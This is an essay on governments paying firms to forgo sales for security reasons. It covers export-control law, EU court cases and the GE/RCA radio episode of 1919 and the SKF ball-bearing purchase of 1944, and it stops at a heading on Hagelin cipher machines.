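# Government compensation for firms that give up sales for security reasons: cases from dual-use technology and what they suggest for AI

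## What it means to pay a firm not to sell

A government that restricts a sale through export controls normally pays the seller nothing. An export control is a legal rule that forbids the transfer of listed goods, software or knowledge to foreign buyers, or requires a license for it. Many of the listed items are dual-use technology, meaning they have both civilian uses and military or other security-relevant ones. The purpose of the controls is denial, which means keeping a product or capability from a particular adversary. The public gets whatever security this brings, while the firm bears the cost of the lost sale.

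Since 1919 governments have occasionally compensated firms for giving up sales for security reasons. Officials have bought up a product to keep it from an enemy, paid a manufacturer a retainer, covered an exporter's losses, or given a firm a home market to replace the foreign one it gave up. These episodes were never part of a single policy, and some of the people involved would not have called the money compensation. They are still the nearest thing to a precedent for deciding who should bear the cost of such lost sales, which became a practical question in 2025 and 2026, when firms held back AI chips and models for security reasons.

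### The no-payment rule

Congress set the current American rules in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which is chapter 58 of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2021). The Act has no clause compensating firms for lost sales, though legislators had the economic effects of controls in mind. They made it national policy to use controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy", and they required a yearly report on how the controls affect American scientific and technological leadership. They also asked for a plan to help small and medium-sized businesses with licensing through counselling and seminars, and barred the government from charging for licence applications.

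A signed contract does not help the exporter either, because the same chapter of the U.S. Code requires the President to apply controls whether or not the export fulfils a purchase order or other contract. Congress also exempted most decisions under the Act from the ordinary statute on judicial review of agencies, so a firm has little room to argue in court that officials weighed its losses badly. If it ships anyway, the statutory civil penalty is up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. In an example from Bown (2020), the Trump administration began in January 2020 to require a special licence for selling certain satellite-imagery software abroad, and a refusal would eliminate the seller's export revenue.

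Earlier law offered firms slightly more relief. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedures for hardship relief from export controls* (2014), a firm that had historically exported a newly controlled good could petition the Secretary of Commerce for a hardship exemption. The exemption gave the firm permission to sell, not a payment, and Congress repealed the procedure when it passed the 2018 Act.

The one compensation clause in American export-control law concerns payment by firms that made prohibited sales, and it provides nothing for firms that give up sales. Congress added it in 1988, and it remains in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. It applies to foreign firms that broke the controls of the Coordinating Committee, the group through which Western governments restricted sales to the Soviet bloc. If a violation substantially improved Soviet capabilities in a field such as submarine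 warfare, the President had to open talks about compensation from the firm, in proportion to what the United States and its allies would spend on new defences.

European Union law is similar. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2016)616* (2016) sets out the articles of the EU's dual-use regulation, which took effect in September 2021, under the number of the original proposal. Under Article 16, national authorities may refuse an export authorisation, and may annul, suspend, modify or revoke one they have already granted. They must notify the other member states and review each denial within three years. They may also require a licence for an unlisted item if they tell the exporter that it may be meant for, say, a chemical weapons programme. No article gives the exporter a right to payment, though a firm may have a separate claim under its own country's law.

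Two firms asked the EU's courts to create such a right for companies hurt by a lawful embargo, and both lost. Dorsch Consult, a Munich engineering company, had supervised work on an Iraqi motorway, and in February 1990 an Iraqi ministry acknowledged its debt to the firm. Iraq invaded Kuwait that August. The United Nations Security Council imposed an embargo, the European Community wrote it into its own law, and Iraq retaliated by freezing the property of companies from the participating states. Dorsch asked the Community to cover the debt. In *Dorsch Consult Ingenieurgesellschaft mbH v Council of the European Union* (2000), the European Court of Justice left open whether the Community could ever be liable for a lawful act. If it could, the court held, the firm would have to prove real damage, a causal link to the Community's act, and that the damage was "unusual and special". The lower court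 had found that Dorsch failed on every count. The firm had not shown that Iraq definitively refused to pay, the embargo originated with the Security Council, Iraq's other creditors were in the same position, and Iraq had been a high-risk country even before the invasion.

The Greek arms maker EVO also lost its claim for $75,451,500, mostly the unpaid price of ammunition it had finished delivering in May 1989. In *Elliniki Viomichania Oplon AE (EVO) v Council of the European Union* (2002), the Court of First Instance found no causal link between the embargo and the loss, because the embargo did not cover payment for shipments completed more than a year before it began. Both firms were seeking payment for work already done. A company claiming lost profit on a sale it never made has a harder case, since it must also prove that the sale would have taken place.

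The same court later went a little further, in a case that grew out of the trade dispute between the EU and the United States over bananas. According to *European Court rejects damages claim from innocent bystanders*, a note from the American Society of International Law, the judges accepted for the first time that a firm bearing a disproportionate share of the burden might have a right to compensation for harm caused by lawful conduct, though they rejected the claim. They counted damage as unusual when it exceeded the economic risk inherent in the sector. That test is hard for makers of dual-use goods to meet, because being refused a licence is a normal risk of their trade.

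American exporters can also argue that the restriction amounts to a taking, a government appropriation of property for which the Constitution requires just compensation. The precedents are discouraging. The law blog inversecondemnation points to *Omnia* (1923), in which the Supreme Court found that the government had not taken a company's contract when it requisitioned the steel the company was due to receive.

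### What counts as compensation

Forgone revenue means the sales a firm would have made without the restriction. Compensation for it is money, or something worth money, that a government gives a firm because the firm delays, restricts or abandons an otherwise lawful sale for security reasons. The payment must be tied to the sale given up, which distinguishes it from several similar kinds of public spending.

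Compensation is most easily confused with ordinary procurement. An air force that buys radios because it needs them is not compensating anybody, even if its order leaves none for other customers. A rough test is whether the government would have bought the same quantity at the same price if no adversary had wanted the goods. Many purchases are part procurement and part compensation, and only the spending beyond what the government would have spent anyway counts as compensation.

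A subsidy pays a firm to do more of something, such as research, whether or not it turns customers away. Some proposals resemble compensation. Contributors to Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, want the United States to pair stricter export controls with tax credits for the affected industries, partly to give firms less reason to lobby against the controls. Compensation has the same motive, but a credit for a whole industry need not match what any one firm has lost, so it is better described as a subsidy.

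Reimbursing a firm's compliance costs is also different from paying it not to sell. For example, the US government pays smaller telephone carriers to cover the cost of removing and replacing Huawei equipment, not the profit on any sale.

Governments can also help a firm without paying it. *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Shield U.S. Companies from Foreign Judgment Enforcement* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a bill for companies that stopped business in Russia to comply with American sanctions and export controls. The bill would give them a defence in American courts against attempts to enforce foreign judgments over the business they dropped. This would help protect a firm from having to pay damages to its former customer, but it would not make up for the lost sales.

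A government that does decide to pay has seven main instruments:

- Preclusive purchase: it buys goods mainly so that an adversary cannot have them.
- Exclusive-use contract: it buys a product or service, and the seller agrees to supply nobody else.
- Retainer: it pays a regular fee, and the firm limits what it sells or to whom.
- Indemnity: it promises to make good a loss after the loss has occurred and the firm has proved it.
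- Export-credit insurance: it backs a policy that pays out when a foreign buyer defaults or, under some policies, when the exporter's own government blocks delivery.
- Price floor: it guarantees the seller at least a set price and pays any shortfall.
- Protected market: it gives the firm business at home, or shelter from competitors there, in place of the foreign sales.

These forms of compensation differ mainly in who bears the risk of a wrong guess. With a purchase or a retainer, the two sides agree on a sum in advance, so the government overpays if the foreign sale would have fallen through anyway. With an indemnity, the firm has to wait for payment and prove its loss. A price floor may cost the government nothing if the market price stays high. A protected market may never appear in a budget, because customers and excluded competitors bear much of the cost.

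### Measuring the loss

Firms and newspapers tend to describe a blocked sale by its revenue. The loss to the firm is smaller in most cases:

loss = profit expected without the restriction − profit actually earned − profit recovered by selling elsewhere or later

Suppose a foreign buyer orders 100 machines from a company at $1 million each. Each machine costs $700,000 to build, and the company builds them as it ships them. It expects revenue of $100 million and a profit of $30 million. After it has delivered 20 machines, the government blocks the rest. The company then finds another buyer for 50 machines at $900,000 each. A year later the government lifts the restriction, and the original customer buys the last 30 at the old price. The profit on that final sale is $9 million, but because it comes a year late, it is worth about $8.2 million at the time of the ban, assuming an interest rate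 of 10 per cent.

| Step | Profit | Loss remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Expected on the full order | $30.0 million | $30.0 million |
| Earned on 20 machines before the ban | $6.0 million | $24.0 million |
| Recovered from another buyer (50 machines) | $10.0 million | $14.0 million |
| Recovered a year later (30 machines) | $8.2 million | $5.8 million |

The ban stopped $80 million of sales and cost the company $5.8 million. A government that paid the company $80 million would give it a windfall of more than $74 million above its actual loss.

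The gap can be narrower. If the company had already built the 80 machines when the ban came and nobody else wanted them, it would have lost the $56 million it spent building them as well as the $24 million in profit, for a total of $80 million. Software is often closer to this case, since the developer spends most of the money before the first sale and an extra copy costs little. Resale and delay still reduce the loss, but counting lost profit instead of lost revenue lowers the figure much less than it does for unbuilt machines.

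Expected profit is the hardest figure to estimate, because the sale never happened and the firm knows far more about it than the government does. An estimate could be too high, since the customer might have cancelled or bargained the price down. It could also be too low, because a customer who turns to a rival during the ban may never come back, and the firm then loses later orders as well as the blocked one.

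A National Academies study set out to value the foreign sales of American manufactured goods that security controls affected, counting direct exports and sales by affiliates of US companies. Such a total can include sales that went ahead under licence, so it does not show how much firms lost. The study also examined how officials processed individual licences, because delay and uncertainty had long been a significant problem, especially for smaller exporters. A late licence harms the firm even when officials grant it, as the last row of the table shows. In the 2018 Act, Congress urged officials to decide on applications within about 30 days.

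### Four questions for each case

Payments that look alike can turn out to be quite different arrangements, and four questions help to tell them apart.

1. Could the government have compelled the firm anyway? If it had the legal power to forbid the sale, it chose to pay, perhaps for speed, secrecy or goodwill. If the firm was foreign, or no law covered the product, money may have been the only lever.

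2. What exactly was paid for? It might be the goods themselves, a promise about future customers, or a loss already suffered. A government that buys this year's output has no claim on next year's unless the contract covers it.

3. How was the loss measured? Some governments have required proof of lost profit. Others have simply bargained, and a bargained sum reflects what each side could threaten as much as what the firm lost.

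4. Did the denial hold? The danger is substitution, in which the adversary replaces the denied product with another supplier's product, with a different product or with one of its own. Congress acknowledged the problem in the U.S. Code, where it found that controls by one country alone are generally less effective for items widely available from foreign sources, and it told the Commerce Department to set up a process for checking whether a comparable foreign product exists. A government that pays for restraint has the same reason to check, and should do so before it agrees on a price.

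## Radio transmitters, 1919: a protected market in place of a foreign sale

In April 1919 two US Navy officers persuaded General Electric (GE) to break off talks over an order worth about $3 million for radio transmitters. The buyers were British Marconi, which had led the world in radio before the war, and its American subsidiary. The government gave GE no cash, although American officials later paid a maker of cipher machines. Instead the officers promised to help GE set up an American radio company that could buy the transmitters. That company became the Radio Corporation of America (RCA).

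### The alternator and the fear of British control

Early transmitters made radio waves with electric sparks. Each spark produced a burst of waves that died away quickly and spread over many frequencies, so stations interfered with each other. A continuous wave keeps to one frequency and is much easier to pick out. The Alexanderson alternator, which the GE engineer Ernst Alexanderson designed, produced continuous waves the way a power station produces alternating current, but its current alternated tens of thousands of times a second.

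GE installed a 50-kilowatt alternator at American Marconi's station in New Brunswick, New Jersey, in 1917. The Navy, which ran the station during the war, found that the alternator outperformed the existing 350-kilowatt spark transmitter. A 200-kilowatt model followed in September 1918. It carried most of the radio traffic with Europe until February 1920, according to *The Continuous Wave* (Aitken, 1985).

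Naval officers cared who owned such machines because Britain already dominated the undersea telegraph cables. Rear Admiral W. H. G. Bullard, one of the two officers, recalled from his time in the Far East that American business messages had often been held up on foreign cables. Radio offered a way around the cables, unless Marconi controlled radio too. Aitken thinks these fears were exaggerated. Marconi had no modern high-power transmitter of its own. The British government, which Americans assumed was working closely with the company, chose another engineer to build the first two stations of its imperial radio network.

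The Navy had first tried to restrict GE's sales without compensating the company. In June 1918 an officer told E. P. Edwards, who handled GE's radio sales, that the Navy would buy alternators only if GE promised not to sell them to anyone else in the United States without government consent, even after the war. Edwards refused, saying the Navy had paid the Federal Telegraph Company, which made a rival transmitter, $3 million for a similar promise. Aitken says this figure was too high, but the Navy had bought Federal's patents that year.

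### The order GE gave up

GE and the Marconi companies resumed talks in late February 1919. By the end of March, the Marconi side was ready to order at least 24 of the 200-kilowatt machines, 14 for the American company and 10 or more for the British one. Aitken gives the price as $125,000 each, or $3 million for 24. Howeth's *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963) puts the offer at $3,048,000, or $127,000 each.

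Marconi's negotiators wanted "sole and exclusive rights" to the alternator, according to RCA's *Why America Leads In Radio* (1924). GE refused to grant them, but even without exclusive rights, the order Marconi proposed would have kept GE's factory busy until at least the summer of 1921, and other customers would have had to wait.

The two sides could not agree on royalties. GE wanted a share of the revenue from every station that used an alternator, at first 7.5 per cent and then 5. Edward Nally, the head of American Marconi, instead offered $1 million on top of the purchase price, and GE turned him down. Alexanderson estimated that a 5 per cent royalty would bring in $370,000 a year.

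How much GE gave up depends on whether it would have made the sale. Owen Young, GE's vice-president and general counsel, recalled in 1937 that the deal was worth about $5 million and that everything except the royalty was settled. But GE's letters from the time, which Aitken read, show that the people closest to the talks were the least confident of success. Edwards had suggested trying Western Union instead. Aitken still believes that GE would have signed some deal eventually, because it had no other large customer.

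Even if the sale had been certain, GE's profit would have been much less than $3 million. In 1917 Edwards had estimated that selling ten machines for $1,275,000 would cover the remaining development costs and leave a profit of $502,730. Neither GE nor the Navy seems to have made a similar calculation in 1919 to decide what the company was owed.

### Young's question

On 29 March 1919 Young wrote to tell Franklin D. Roosevelt, then Acting Secretary of the Navy, that GE was negotiating with Marconi. Aitken reads the letter as a warning that the Navy would have to act quickly if it wanted to stop the sale. Roosevelt proposed a conference for 11 April. Commander Stanford Hooper, who ran the Navy's Radio Division and was a friend of Edwards, arranged a meeting at GE's New York offices on 8 April rather than wait for the conference. He briefed Bullard, the new director of naval communications,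 on the train there.

Bullard appealed to the GE executives' patriotism and asked them not to sell alternators to either Marconi company. Young answered that GE had spent a great deal on the alternator and that the Marconi companies were practically the only large customers in sight, and he asked how GE was to get its money back.

Bullard had no answer that morning. After lunch, Hooper proposed that a new American company buy the alternators and run the country's long-distance radio. The Navy would do what it properly could to give the company a monopoly, let it use the Navy's patents, and help it win concessions abroad. On 9 April GE told Marconi that the talks were over.

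GE had acted on a request, but one it could not easily ignore. Young told Nally in May that GE had so much business with the government that it had to obey even "an office boy or a clerk" in Washington. Aitken wonders whether Young believed this or was trying to make an awkward retreat look better. The Navy had more obvious power over American Marconi, whose stations it still held. In July Hooper threatened to remove the alternator from New Brunswick before returning the station, which would have left the company without a usable transatlantic transmitter.

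### Whether Wilson sent a message

During the lunch break on 8 April, Bullard took Young aside and told him as a "state secret" that President Wilson himself wanted the sale stopped. Young told GE's chairman but did not speak of it publicly until 1929, after Wilson and Bullard had both died. Senators were questioning him about RCA, and he used what Bullard had told him to suggest that the company owed its existence to the President.

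Wilson's doctor, Cary Grayson, supported the story at the same hearings. He testified that in Paris in March 1919 Wilson had asked to be reminded of an important message for Young about American rights in radio. Howeth accepts this account and adds that Bullard was staying in the same hotel as Wilson at the time.

Aitken doubts this account. He concludes that Wilson probably gave a general instruction to look after American interests in radio, which Bullard turned into a request about the Marconi sale. Hooper recalled that a few days before the New York meeting, Bullard knew only that something in radio needed attention and had "no inkling" of what the President had in mind. In a 1923 article, Bullard wrote that he first heard officially of the sale after he returned to Washington, and he did not mention Wilson. Grayson's diary has no record of the message either.

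This version is more convincing. Secrecy could explain why Bullard left Wilson out of a published article, but not why he would have seemed so puzzled in private with Hooper, who was on his side. Young had little reason to check a story that gave GE a patriotic way out of a difficult negotiation.

### What GE received

The Navy's offer soon shrank. GE's lawyers and naval officials drafted a contract, and GE itself asked to remove the promises of a monopoly, which were likely to cause trouble in Congress. The draft still gave the new company permanent radio frequencies and GE ownership of the Navy's patents. In return, GE and the new company would need the Navy's written consent to sell long-distance equipment to anyone else. But Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels wanted the government to own the radio stations. When he returned from Europe in May, he refused to sign without Congress's approval,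 and the contract lapsed. Hooper advised Young to go ahead anyway.

GE now had to spend its own money to obtain the market it had been promised. The Navy would not tolerate a foreign shareholder in American radio, so GE bought British Marconi's 364,826 shares in American Marconi. It paid $2,212,738 in cash and also gave British Marconi the rights to its radio patents in the British Empire, which the two sides valued at $735,000. Aitken calculates the full price at just under $8.08 a share, compared with about $4.50 on the New York market that spring. He attributes the premium that British Marconi's shareholders received to American nationalism.

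GE chartered RCA in Delaware on 17 October 1919, and American Marconi's shareholders voted on 20 November to transfer their business to RCA. The details in the table come from Aitken and Howeth.

| What GE hoped for | What it got |
|---|---|
| A buyer for the alternators | RCA ordered 12 at $127,000 each and paid the $1,524,000 in its own preferred shares. |
| American Marconi's business | RCA took over the stations, the staff and a contract to maintain the radios on 400 US Shipping Board ships. GE's comptroller had valued American Marconi at $12 million. |
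| A share of the profits | GE received 2 million common shares in RCA for its patents, and preferred shares for the money it put in. |
| Future manufacturing orders | RCA agreed to buy its radio equipment from GE and to act as GE's sales agent. |
| The Navy's patents | RCA never got a licence, because it refused to license its own patents to the Navy in exchange. |
| A legal monopoly | Congress never granted one. |
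| Official goodwill | Bullard endorsed the merger before the shareholders' vote and later attended RCA's board meetings for the government. The Navy returned the stations on 1 March 1920. |

RCA made a small operating loss up to the end of 1920 and a profit of more than $400,000 in 1921. Its common shares paid no dividend during the 1920s. It is therefore hard to say whether GE did better than it would have by filling the Marconi order, particularly as vacuum-tube transmitters were making the alternator obsolete by 1923. GE built only 20 of the 200-kilowatt machines in all, fewer than Marconi had been ready to order in 1919.

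The arrangement failed almost immediately as a way to keep the technology from other countries. In July 1919 GE's negotiators told Bullard that they would probably sell some alternators to British Marconi. He asked only that the deal include an agreement on exchanging radio traffic. GE helped to install two at Marconi's station in Carnarvon, Wales, in 1920 and 1921. Others went to Poland and Sweden, and Japan built one from GE's blueprints. The Navy did get American control of the U.S. end of the transatlantic service, which Hooper had wanted all along.

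### The cost in market power

The Navy intended RCA to have a monopoly of long-distance telegraphy, but RCA's power came mainly from vacuum tubes, which amplify radio signals and would soon be needed in millions of home receivers. In 1919 several companies held patents on the tubes, and none could lawfully make the best type without the others' permission. The Navy urged GE and the telephone company AT&T to settle the matter, and in July 1920 they agreed to share their radio patents. AT&T also bought $2.5 million of RCA shares. The United Fruit Company, which had radio interests, and the electrical manufacturer Westinghouse joined the patent pool in 1921.

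The pool ended a deadlock that had kept good tubes off the market, but it left the public with one lawful manufacturer, GE, and one seller, RCA, for more than two years. RCA would not sell tubes to rival ship-radio companies, or to shipowners who did not use its equipment or maintenance service. Hooper complained to Young in December 1920 that people at RCA were determined to have a monopoly. Young asked him to be patient, and the Navy had no signed contract that would have let it insist.

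RCA relaxed the rules for ships in 1922, just as broadcasting created a far larger market. Americans bought 100,000 receivers that year and 550,000 the next. RCA sued manufacturers whose sets could take tubes made for amateurs and was slow to license competitors. Howeth, who approved of the Navy's part in founding the company, thought this policy cost RCA's shareholders and the public millions of dollars.

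Public anger led the House of Representatives to order an inquiry. In a report dated 1 December 1923, the Federal Trade Commission (1924) examined the control of patents, traffic agreements with foreign companies and the sale of equipment. According to Time's *A Radio Monopoly?*, the Commission concluded that RCA had a virtual monopoly of the radio industry. It then issued a formal complaint against eight companies, including RCA, GE, AT&T, Westinghouse and United Fruit (Time, *Radio Monopoly?*).

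GE's president, Gerard Swope, replied in a newspaper item headed *A Short History of Radio* that the company "was induced to take the lead" in reorganising American Marconi so that the country's radio would be free of foreign control. His claim was largely true, but GE had little written proof. In 1919 Roosevelt had insisted on deleting from the draft contract a line saying GE had formed the new company at the government's suggestion. Aitken thinks a federal charter would have given RCA a much stronger defence.

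Navy officers had encouraged GE to create RCA in 1919, but in 1930 the government charged RCA under the Sherman Antitrust Act, the main American law against monopolies. A 1932 consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces, made GE and Westinghouse give up RCA.

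## Ball bearings, 1944: buying what Germany would have bought

In 1944 the American and British governments paid a Swedish company, Svenska Kullagerfabriken (SKF), to send fewer ball bearings to Germany for five months. GE, by contrast, had given up its Marconi order in return for promises. The Allies agreed to cover only some of SKF's losses, and by the autumn the two sides disagreed about which ones.

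### Preclusive buying in the war

Allied officials had by then made preclusive purchases in several neutral countries. The US Commercial Company, a government corporation, did the American buying, usually alongside the British. According to Hazard's *State Trading in History and Theory*, the purchases even included Turkish hazelnuts, because the Germans could extract an oil from them for use in mechanical fuses.

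The Allies seldom relied on money alone. They also signed war trade agreements, which let a neutral country import essential goods through the blockade if it limited its exports to Germany. They blacklisted firms that helped the enemy and refused to license exports to them. The Foreign Economic Administration (1944), the agency in charge of American economic warfare, told Congress that Germany had a contract for 90,000 tons of Turkish chrome in 1943 but received 47,000, and credited the shortfall to preclusive buying "and other allied activities". It also reported that Spain and Portugal, which supplied nearly all of Germany's tungsten, stopped almost all shipments only after the Allies had withheld oil from Spain for several months.

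### Why Swedish bearings mattered

Bearings use balls or rollers to reduce friction between moving parts. Aircraft engines, tanks, guns and submarines all need them. SKF and its subsidiaries had a near monopoly of high-quality bearings in Europe, according to Golson's *The Economics of Neutrality* (2011). SKF part-owned a British manufacturer in Luton and a much larger German one, VKF, whose main plants were in the Bavarian town of Schweinfurt. SKF also had a subsidiary in Philadelphia.

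American bombers attacked Schweinfurt in force on 17 August and 14 October 1943. A State Department history, *Allied Relations and Negotiations With Sweden*, describes the campaign against the town as the most disastrous American daylight bombing of the war. The campaign cut German bearing production by at least a quarter, but the Germans kept production going by spreading it among other sites. Imports could help fill the gap, and SKF's Swedish factories supplied up to 70 per cent of them, according to a 1975 study by the Swedish economic historian Martin Fritz, cited in the history.

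The Allies had already tried to restrict this trade. In September 1943 Sweden agreed to reduce its bearing exports to Germany, among other concessions, in return for more oil and rubber. The Allies also placed large orders of their own. That November the British government told Parliament that these orders had fully booked Sweden's capacity for the more important types of bearing for some time ahead (Hansard, 1943).

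The assurance was too optimistic. On 26 February 1944 John Winant, the American ambassador in London, telegraphed Washington that, according to a secret report from Sweden, Allied buying had failed to keep small bearings from Germany (*The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Winant) to the Secretary of State*). After further raids, officials in London no longer thought that small bearings, or any other particular type, mattered most. They worried that Germany would change its Swedish orders to replace whatever the bombers had just destroyed, or would take most of its 1944 quota in the first months of the year. Buying up selected bearings could prevent neither, so the Allies needed some control over what SKF sent to Germany.

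### The Griffis mission

On 5 April Secretary of State Cordell Hull (1944), in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Winant)*, initially suggested promising SKF large purchases that year and the next if it stopped all deliveries to Germany and German-occupied Europe at once. The United States would provide "whatever amount is necessary". Later that month Hull passed on the terms of the Foreign Economic Administration, which wanted SKF to stop supplying bearings, bearing machinery and special steels for the rest of the war. Britain was to pay a fair share.

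The agency sent Stanton Griffis, the chairman of Paramount Pictures, to negotiate. He reached Stockholm in early May and met the bankers Jacob and Marcus Wallenberg, whose family bank owned SKF, as Blunden reported in *American's Mission*. Griffis said he wanted to settle the question on a "purely business basis" with the firms, not the Swedish government, according to the Evening Star's *Swedish Ball-Bearings* (1944). United Press reported in the Grey River Argus' *Swedish Ball-Bearings* (1944) that he could spend up to $30 million, enough to buy everything SKF made.

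Diplomats had been making little progress with the Swedish government. In a letter of 19 May, quoted in the State Department history, Hull told the American military chiefs that the Swedes expected a German attack if they complied fully with Allied demands. They also doubted that their bearings were as important as the Allies claimed, and suspected that the Allies' real aim was to drag Sweden into the war. A private contract avoided some of this difficulty because it did not require the Swedish government to announce a policy change that Germany might treat as hostile.

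The talks were less businesslike than Griffis suggested. In April the US State Department drafted a note to the Swedish government, warning that if Sweden refused, Washington would seriously consider measures "directly against SKF". The department also complained in the note about the attitude of SKF officials towards Germany, and named Harald Hamberg, a director in Gothenburg. While Griffis was in Stockholm, newspapers reported that General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, had asked for an investigation of SKF's Philadelphia subsidiary. The US government might seize it if investigators found that Germans controlled it. Shares in Swedish bearing companies fell several points on 11 May. Time pointed out that Sweden got its chrome from Turkey by way of Germany, so Turkey's decision to stop chrome shipments to Germany might also hurt SKF.

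Griffis settled for much less than a complete stop to shipments. According to the State Department history, the US Commercial Company agreed to pay about $5 million for part of SKF's output from June to October. An Associated Press report of 13 June, in the Otago Daily Times' *Swedish Ball-Bearings* (1944), described the result as a "very substantial reduction" in shipments. When a member of the British Parliament asked two weeks later whether deliveries had ended, the minister responsible, Dingle Foot, replied, "I did not say that" (Hansard, 1944).

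The price looks closer to what Germany would have paid for the bearings than to the profit SKF lost. Golson puts SKF's exports to Germany in 1943 at 46 million kronor. Five months at that rate would come to about 19 million kronor, or $4.6 million at the wartime exchange rate of roughly 4.2 kronor to the dollar. Sweden had promised to export less in 1944, so Germany might well have bought less than that. But the Allies also got bearings they could use or sell, so not all of the payment was a windfall for SKF.

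The date of the deal is unclear. The State Department history dates it to April, but Griffis had not left for Sweden when Hull set out the conditions in the second half of that month. On 12 May Blunden still saw no evidence that the mission would succeed. A note of 16 June from Paramount Film Service (1944) describes newsreel footage of Griffis leaving the Wallenbergs' bank in Stockholm with the signed agreements. A signing in the first half of June fits this evidence best. The Allies nevertheless accepted responsibility for losses from 12 May, so SKF had probably begun holding back shipments during the talks, or the parties backdated the terms.

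### "Due solely to the operation of this agreement"

The Griffis agreement combined a purchase with an indemnity. It expired on 12 October, and SKF stopped all its bearing exports to Germany. The company asked the Allies to cover its losses after that date too, but Edward Stettinius, then Acting Secretary of State, refused in a telegram to London later that month (US State Department, *The Acting Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom*, 1944).

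Stettinius fully accepted the obligation to reimburse SKF for the period from 12 May to 12 October, and the Allies had also agreed to place additional orders worth more than 10 million kronor (about $2.4 million). But he relied on a clause that limited Allied liability to losses "due solely to the operation of this agreement". He would pay for a bearing only if, without the agreement, SKF would have shipped it before 12 October, not merely manufactured it by then.

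| Bearings intended for Germany | Would the Allies pay? |
|---|---|
| SKF would have shipped them between 12 May and 12 October | Yes, if only the agreement stopped the shipment |
| SKF made them before 12 October to ship later | No |
| SKF made them after 12 October | No |

The difference between making and shipping mattered because SKF was still producing bearings. Stettinius had heard that Hamberg expected the Allies to take over bearings meant for shipment after the deadline, and he wanted the company told "without delay" that they would not. Otherwise SKF could have gone on filling its warehouses at Allied expense. This is a case of moral hazard, in which protection against a loss gives a firm less reason to avoid it.

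The word "solely" could have narrowed the claim further. Sweden had closed its Baltic ports to foreign ships in September. If the closure would have stopped a consignment anyway, the Allies could argue that the agreement was not the only cause of the loss. But German ships could still load at Gothenburg and Malmö, so SKF could answer that it would have used those ports. Stettinius did not raise the point, but British experts were preparing to go to Sweden to settle the accounts, and he wanted an American to join them.

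He also denied any moral obligation, arguing that the United States had always wanted Sweden to stop exporting bearings completely. That argument would also have ruled out the payments for May to October, which he accepted. The main change since May was in the Allies' bargaining position. In May they needed SKF's consent, and Sweden still feared a German attack. By October Germany was plainly losing, and SKF had more to fear from the Allies.

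SKF had made four other requests, mostly about its position after the war. Stettinius promised that the United States would not discriminate against the company in future, though he denied that it had ever done so. He said the Allies would treat SKF's German factories like similar property belonging to other neutral owners, and would look sympathetically at its need for raw materials. He gave only a general answer about post-war trade policy to a vague request for "facilities for exports". SKF had factories on both sides of the war, so these assurances may have been worth as much to it as a few more months of payments.

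### A threat by request

A few days before the deadline, SKF asked the Allies to send it a threatening letter. Herschel Johnson (1944) reported on 6 October, in *The Minister in Sweden (Johnson) to the Secretary of State*, that the company was preparing to stop all its bearing exports to Germany on the 12th. SKF and Erik Boheman, the senior official at the Swedish Foreign Ministry, wanted Johnson and his British colleague to send the letter first, with a copy to the Foreign Ministry. It would give SKF a week to end the exports or face blacklisting, the loss of its other export markets even after the war, and the seizure of its property in countries under Allied control. Johnson proposed to sign the letter with his colleague and deliver it the next day unless Washington objected.

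Johnson did not explain the request, but SKF and the Swedish government most likely wanted proof that they had acted under duress. German troops still occupied Norway, and SKF's largest subsidiary was in Germany. The company could show the letter to German officials who accused it of taking sides, and perhaps to German customers who claimed damages for undelivered orders. The government could say that a private firm had given in to foreign pressure, although the government had itself encouraged SKF to stop, according to the US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Minister in Sweden (Johnson)* (1944), which instructed Johnson to thank the Foreign Minister for that encouragement.

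The threat was believable because the Allies had been considering something similar. In late September the US State Department had proposed warning the Foreign Minister that it might take "direct action" against Swedish companies that exported to Germany. But the letter weakened SKF's case for more money. If the company stopped because the Allies were about to blacklist it, its losses after 12 October came from the threat, not the expired agreement.

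### How much the payment achieved

Sweden's bearing exports to Germany fell 83 per cent, from 6,129 tons in 1943 to 1,016 tons in 1944, according to Fritz's *German-Swedish Economic Relations During World War II*. The Griffis agreement accounts for only part of the drop, because the 1943 trade agreement had already lowered the limit for 1944 and SKF exported nothing to Germany after 12 October.

Germany replaced much of what it lost by buying the material to make its own bearings. The 1943 agreement restricted finished bearings but not the high-grade steel used to make them. Fritz's figures show that exports of that steel to Germany rose by 8,300 tons, from 12,520 in 1943 to 20,820 in 1944, while deliveries of bearings fell by about 5,100 tons. Sweden also supplied more machinery for making bearings. The State Department history reports that Sweden undertook to deliver 30,000 tons of the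 steel, mostly through an SKF subsidiary, and concludes that this largely offset the cut in finished bearings.

A ton of steel was less useful to Germany than a ton of finished bearings, because turning it into bearings took workers and undamaged factories and wasted some of the metal. But steel was still a serious gap in an agreement meant to weaken the German bearing industry.

By 1944 the Allies knew the danger of substitution, although they may not have known its scale. Fritz says that they were "completely unconscious" of the substitution, but Winant's February telegram called for limits on bearing machinery, and the terms Hull passed on in April covered both machinery and special steels. In late September American officials still thought that German ships could collect such steels from Gothenburg and Malmö. The Allies had seen the problem before Griffis signed but had not managed to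 fix it.

They also had no control over bearings that SKF already held outside Sweden. Berger and Magner report in *Swedish shipments to Nazis may have been ransom for captured Swedes* that in September 1944 Hamberg ordered SKF's affiliates in Germany and the occupied countries to hand their stocks to the German authorities. They suggest that this may have helped free Swedish businessmen whom the Gestapo had arrested in Warsaw, but concede that Hamberg may simply have been preparing for the October deadline.

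Even a complete Swedish embargo would have had a limited effect. Golson traces about 58 per cent of Germany's bearings to Swedish-controlled companies, but VKF made most of them inside Germany, and direct exports from Sweden made up only about 10 per cent of German supply. The Germans had also used bearings extravagantly before the raids, and their engineers found that many products could work with fewer. Golson concludes that withholding Swedish bearings and machines would have slowed the German war effort but not ended it.

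The $5 million may still have been well spent. The agreement covered the months of the Normandy landings and the Allied advance across France, when even a temporary shortage could have been useful, and it was cheap compared with another raid on Schweinfurt. But the Allies were paying for a delay, and Germany could use the time to adapt.

In November the Americans tried to end the rest of Sweden's trade with Germany, this time with goods instead of cash. Stettinius (1944), in *The Acting Secretary of State to the Minister in Sweden (Johnson)*, offered synthetic rubber and tyre materials if Sweden would stop all exports to Germany as soon as the shipment arrived. Sweden ended the trade that month.

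## Cipher machines, 1951 to 1970: paying Hagelin to restrict his customers

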